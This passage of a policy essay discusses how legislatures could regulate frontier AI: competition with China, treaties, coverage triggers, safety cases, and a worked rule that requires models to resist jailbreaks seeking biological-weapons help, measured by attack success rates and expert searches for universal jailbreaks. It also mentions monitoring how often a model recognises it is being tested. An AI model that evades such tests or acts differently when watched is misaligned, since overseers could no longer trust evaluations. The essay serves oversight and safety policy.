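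Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

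The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details. On 3 December his officials met six American AI companies, which promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

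These announcements make an agreement to wait a little more likely, because governments that warn each other about incidents and share testing methods would find it easier to check later promises. But they don't require any Chinese or American developer to wait, and a legislator deciding in December 2026 could not assume that China would wait if the United States did.

China's ability to go ahead matters as much as its willingness. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has recently limited Chinese companies' use of them in data centres outside China. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he has a political reason to say so. If Chinese developers were a year behind, they would be unlikely to overtake the Americans during a six-month wait, but could easily do so during a five-year one. So *q* rises with *t*, and competition with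 China is a much stronger objection to a long or open-ended ban than to a short delay.

A country can also lose its lead if someone steals a model. Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and tighter limits on chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A country that kept its most capable models off the market but stored them carelessly could lose both their benefits and its lead.

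### Replies to the argument from competition

A country with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there. A Swiss drug company that wants American customers has to satisfy the FDA. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this power the "Brussels effect". She argues that it works best when making separate products for different markets would be difficult or expensive.

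AI companies can easily release a model in some countries and withhold it from others, so a rule on release might change little abroad. A rule on how developers train a model would have more effect there, because a company that wants to sell the same model everywhere would have to follow the strictest country's rule. Neither rule would restrain a foreign army or a foreign company willing to sell only at home.

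A treaty could reach those developers if their governments joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge biological weapons programme in secret. An AI treaty would need inspections. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would struggle to tell from outside whether the computers were training a forbidden model or doing something harmless.

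Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to persuade the G20 to adopt an AI safety pact at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese support, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped, because the race "is the product of choices". He is right, but each government or company controls only its own choice, so a treaty would help.

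Others reply that a rival's wrongdoing does not excuse one's own. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. An AI company may also make a great deal of money, but it is otherwise in much the same position as George when it says a less careful rival would replace it.

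Restraint may not be futile either. Suppose two developers each create a separate 5% chance of catastrophe, making the chance of at least one 9.75%. If one waits until it has cut its own risk to 2%, the total falls to 6.9%, even though its rival has changed nothing. The break-even formula leaves this out because it treats the danger as a single event that happens whichever developer gets there first. That assumption is wrong for separate accidents at separate companies, though it may be right for the arrival of an AI that nobody can control.

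A company can still argue that it makes the whole industry safer by staying in the lead. That could be true of one company, but several can make the same argument, and they cannot all be the safest. It is also a weak argument against a law that binds them all. A drug company that sold an unapproved medicine could not defend itself by proving that a competitor would have sold it instead.

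## How to write a standard that tightens over time

A legislature that decides to bind developers despite these pressures can write a rule that requires what developers can already do and asks for more later, much as the treaty on health combines a minimum core with progressive realisation. It must also decide which developers the rule covers, what they must show and to whom, how the required level rises, and what happens to a developer that misses it. Companies can weaken the rule at each of these points.

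### Which developers and models to cover

A rule's trigger is the condition that brings a developer or a model under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed one in August 2026 in its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover a developer that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer can work out both figures in advance. But because both conditions must hold, a company that used 10²⁶ operations and spent only $60 million would fall outside the rule, however dangerous its model was. Changing "and" to "or" would close this gap but would also cover more projects that are harmless.

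Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as o1-mini showed, and ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also calls for "capability-based" national regulation. A capability trigger tracks danger more closely, but the developer usually runs the tests. A developer could avoid the rule by giving its model too little time or poor tools and reporting the low score. The drafter can remove this temptation by treating every large model as covered until a proper test shows otherwise.

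OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, perplexity, in November 2026, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a set milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*.

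A developer can measure perplexity while a model is still training, which makes it a useful early warning. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that figures from different companies are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous by training it to reason for longer. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

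A rule can also cover companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. This makes it easier to reach models that a company uses only internally, which ARI's blueprint would cover too. The drafter would have to count a company together with its subsidiaries and close partners, or the company could split its research among several firms that each stayed below the limit.

### What a developer must show, and to whom

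The rule might require test results, a published plan or a full safety case. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe a possible safety case for training, which would cover alignment training, the isolated environment that holds the model, and live monitoring. Developers should, for example, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set the rate at which the run is blocked. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

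卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI would review the safety case. Another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior research and safety leaders then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

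The written dissent and the automatic stop would work well in a statute because an inspector could check that both existed without deciding whether the model was safe. The veto offers weaker protection because everyone who holds it works for the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempted breach as an incident even when the safeguards stopped it. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

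Someone outside the company therefore has to judge the evidence. ARI would have government examiners check whether a developer follows its published safety plan and whether the plan meets a federal minimum. Private assessors could later take over much of the checking that developers follow their plans, but only the government would decide whether a plan meets the minimum.

ARI also tries to keep private assessors independent. Developers would pay assessors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no assessor could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer. The law would require assessors to rotate and would restrict staff moves between assessors and developers. Once private assessors took over most of the checking, the developer would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A large difference between their findings would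 prompt an inquiry.

Anthropic's draft bill is looser. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to please the developer.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create their own standards body by early 2027. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A regulator needs the companies' knowledge, but a leading company might recommend standards that its own models already meet and its rivals' models do not. ARI proposes letting companies advise on the standards but not write them.

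### Where to set the level

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use casualty and damage figures to define how bad a disaster must be to count as a catastrophic risk, but they don't define how likely it must be. A judge applying Anthropic's draft might consider a 1% chance enough or require 50%.

Others would put a number on the probability. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they built one, as American physicists had calculated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested using an acceptable level of risk to help set limits on capability, then relying mainly on those limits, because capability is easier to measure than risk.

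Suppose a government will accept a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, and experts estimate that the chance would be one in 100 without safeguards. If every attempt is equally dangerous, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts. If the experts' estimate were one in 1,000, stopping 90% would be enough, and if it were one in ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%. This calculation gives developers a target they can test their safeguards against, but the target will be wrong if the experts' estimate is wrong.

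Computer security already has a published scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five levels by the attackers a developer could keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 3 stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 5 would withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. Nevo and colleagues judged Level 5 impossible without further research, and no company has publicly demonstrated it.

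A statute could require RAND's Level 3 immediately and Level 4 by a set date. It could also forbid developers to train a model whose theft would be catastrophic until they reached Level 5. This conditional prohibition would have a clearer target than "under control", because RAND describes the attackers and recommends many of the defences. Inspectors still couldn't test the defences against a real attack by a foreign government, so they would have to rely on simulated attacks and on checking that the defences were in place.

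### Four ways to raise the level

The simplest method is to write each step and its date into the statute. Companies can plan years ahead, and the rule tightens without further decisions. But the drafter has to guess how fast the technology will develop, and a company may do better by lobbying than by preparing. Europe's car makers had known since 2019 that their limit on average carbon dioxide emissions would fall in 2025. Several expected to miss it, and in 2025 the EU let them meet the limit on average over three years instead. Companies that had prepared lost some of their advantage over those that had not.

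Japan has based energy-efficiency standards on the industry's best performer since the late 1990s. Under its Top Runner programme, officials find the most efficient product on sale in a category, such as air conditioners, and use it to set a target that allows for likely improvements. Several years later, the average efficiency of the products each manufacturer sells must reach that target. Between 1997 and 2004 the efficiency of air conditioners rose by about 68%, slightly more than officials had forecast. The legal penalties are small, but officials can publicly name a company that misses the target.

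For AI, the target might be the share of dangerous requests that the best developer's safeguards block. This would spread good methods quickly, and nobody could call the target impossible. But a leading company might hide its best result to avoid setting a target it would then have to meet. And if every developer performed badly, the target would be low. Averaging results across models would also be a mistake, because nine safe models do not make up for one that helps someone start an epidemic.

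The test matters as much as the target. Japan revised its test for refrigerators in 2006 because many used far more electricity in people's homes than their labels showed.

The EU periodically revises the standards it uses for industrial permits. An office in Seville collects data from factories and works with officials, companies and environmental groups to identify the best available techniques for each industry. The European Commission then publishes the emission levels that these techniques achieve, usually as a range, and existing factories have four years to comply. The EU aims to update the techniques and emission levels every eight years, which would be far too slow for AI. Eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a model whose writing often became incoherent within a page.

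Companies can influence such a process because they supply most of the data and many of the experts. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that 183 of the 352 members of the group working on rules for large power stations were employed by the regulated companies or their lobby groups. National authorities also tended to choose limits at the weak end of the range, so in 2024 the EU told them to set the strictest limit a factory could achieve.

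ARI's blueprint also relies on periodic revision, but the regulator would set the minimum by its own judgement. It would consider what companies had already achieved, and could require more. The regulator could change a technical requirement as methods improved, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. This is a good principle, although it requires care about what to measure. If safeguards still block 99% of dangerous requests but the model has become ten times more useful to a terrorist, the public is less safe.

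The remaining method ties each step to what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, described such rules in 2024 as "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can give serious help with making a biological weapon, the developer must have strong safeguards in place before continuing. The rule does not restrict weak models and tightens only when the danger grows, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes voluntary versions that include tests during training and before and after release, and conditions for halting if the safeguards are insufficient.

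The standard has to make safeguards compulsory before a model becomes dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores can rise by 10 points between one round of testing and the next, the safeguards should be compulsory from 70.

A company can avoid an if-then rule by running weak tests or by disputing that a model has crossed the rule's threshold. If the rule is a voluntary commitment, the company can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A company can't rewrite a statute, but it could still use the other two methods, so an outsider should run the tests.

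Amodei proposes an if-then rule that would let an agency stop models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for the capability thresholds. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it can end before researchers have learned anything. Some safety experts told Common Dreams that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

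A statute could combine these methods by setting a minimum standard for each date, letting the regulator raise it when one developer does better, and adding stricter duties for models that pass a capability threshold.

### When a developer misses a step

A law can fine a developer that misses a step, or it can limit what the developer may do until it catches up. A rich company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. ARI prefers that a developer halt further work or release until it and the regulator settle any disagreement about whether a safeguard is adequate. The delay would cost the developer money, which gives it a reason to produce evidence quickly.

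Nearly every strict rule also needs some relief for unexpected difficulties, but that relief can easily defeat the rule's purpose. EU law restricts lead and several other substances in electronics, with temporary exemptions for uses that have no good substitute. If a company applies to renew an exemption before it expires, the exemption stays in force until the Commission decides, so a slow decision has the same effect as approval. An AI waiver should end on its expiry date unless officials have renewed it.

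Extensions do the least harm when the developer has to prove that it tried every known method, and when it can no longer claim the standard is impossible once a competitor meets it. The statute should allow only one extension and set an interim limit while it lasts. The Clean Air Act's one-year extension for car makers came close to this, although Congress later granted more time. Developers might also agree among themselves not to meet the standard. A regulator can guard against that by letting outside firms try their own safeguards on the developers' models.

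American law also lets makers of heavy engines sell engines that miss a new limit if they pay a penalty on each one, which is meant to cancel their advantage over rivals that complied. In 2012 the EPA let the truck maker Navistar, whose chosen technology had fallen short, keep selling engines if it paid a penalty of up to $1,919 on each. Competitors that had met the limit sued, and a court struck down the arrangement because the EPA had not consulted the public. The EPA later set the maximum penalty at $3,775. Such payments may suit AI failures that a company can compensate for, but they would be indefensible for a model that might kill thousands of people.

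An expiry clause ends the whole law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years. The deadline would force Congress to reconsider rules that might be out of date. But it fits badly with ARI's promise that standards will never fall, because Congress could remove them all by doing nothing. American security rules for chemical plants expired that way in July 2023. A safer clause would require a review and keep the existing rules until Congress replaced them.

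Automatic expiry makes more sense for emergency powers, which officials might abuse. ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

### A rule on misuse from start to finish

The following example of such a rule uses invented limits and dates. It requires models to resist jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons. Testers can measure this resistance better than they can measure loss of control, because they can carry out the attacks themselves.

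The rule covers any model that, without its safeguards, outscores most specialists on a test of practical biology. The agency treats every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as covered until an assessor tests it. The agency picks the assessor, and the developers pay into a common fund.

The assessor sends the model 30,000 attacks from a secret collection and counts how many get useful help. A team of experts then searches for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions. A low average success rate offers little protection if someone can publish a method that nearly always works.

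| From | Highest permitted success rate | Successes allowed in 30,000 attacks | Hours the experts must search without finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 1 in 20 | 1,437 | 5 |
| January 2030 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| January 2032 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 200 |

The permitted rates correspond to 1,500, 30 and 3 successes, but the rule allows fewer because the developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit.

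Developers can probably meet the 2028 level already. Anthropic reported in 2025 that new filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That year, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one model. Nobody knows whether any developer will be able to meet the 2032 level.

The assessor replaces part of the collection every year so that developers cannot train their models on it, and tries each new set on the same old model to check that the attacks have not become easier to resist. A developer may take the test only once every six months. A model whose true rate is exactly at the legal maximum has a 5% chance of passing each test, so without this limit its developer could take the test 14 times in quick succession and have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

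A developer that misses a step has 60 days to stop offering the model to the public. It may still supply laboratories that the agency has approved. The agency can extend the 2030 step once, by one year, but only if no developer has passed and the model allows fewer than 100 successes. It cannot extend the 2032 step. A developer can appeal to a court, but the restriction applies during the appeal.

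Two companies, Alder and Birch, sell covered models.

| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 900 successes, no universal jailbreak in 5 hours. Passes. | 1,300 successes, no universal jailbreak in 5 hours. Passes. |
| January 2030 | 12 successes, none in 40 hours. Passes. | 45 successes, none in 40 hours. Fails. |
| January 2032 | 0 successes, none in 200 hours. Passes. | 2 successes, none in 200 hours. Fails. |

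In 2030 Birch asks for an extension. The agency refuses because Alder has passed, so Birch withdraws its model from public use. It buys a better filter from an outside firm, records 15 successes at its next test in July and returns to the market.

In 2032 Birch objects that two successes in 30,000 is a rate below one in 10,000. That is correct, but with so few successes the true rate could still be about two in 10,000, so Birch has not shown that it meets the limit. Public access ends after 60 days, without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous or decide whether to enforce the rule. Birch can improve its safeguards and try again in July, or train a new model without the dangerous biology, which would fall outside the rule.

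Birch does have one fair complaint. A model with a true rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the law requires, would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. A test of 300,000 attacks with up to 20 successes allowed would pass such a model almost every time, and would still have a 95% chance of catching a model right at the limit. The larger test would cost more, but an unfair test would give companies a good argument for abolishing the rule.

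If Alder had also failed, the public would have lost access to every covered model, though approved laboratories could have kept using them. Congress would have chosen that result openly in 2028. A developer that publishes its weights could not pass at any stage, because users can strip out the safeguards. The statute should therefore explicitly ban publishing the weights of a covered model.

A drafter could use most of this structure for a standard on loss of control. The floor could require existing tests and isolated computers, and a later step could require fewer serious flags in simulated work. No test exists yet for the last row of the table, so the statute could leave the agency to add one once researchers invent it, and restrict the most capable models to isolated research until then.
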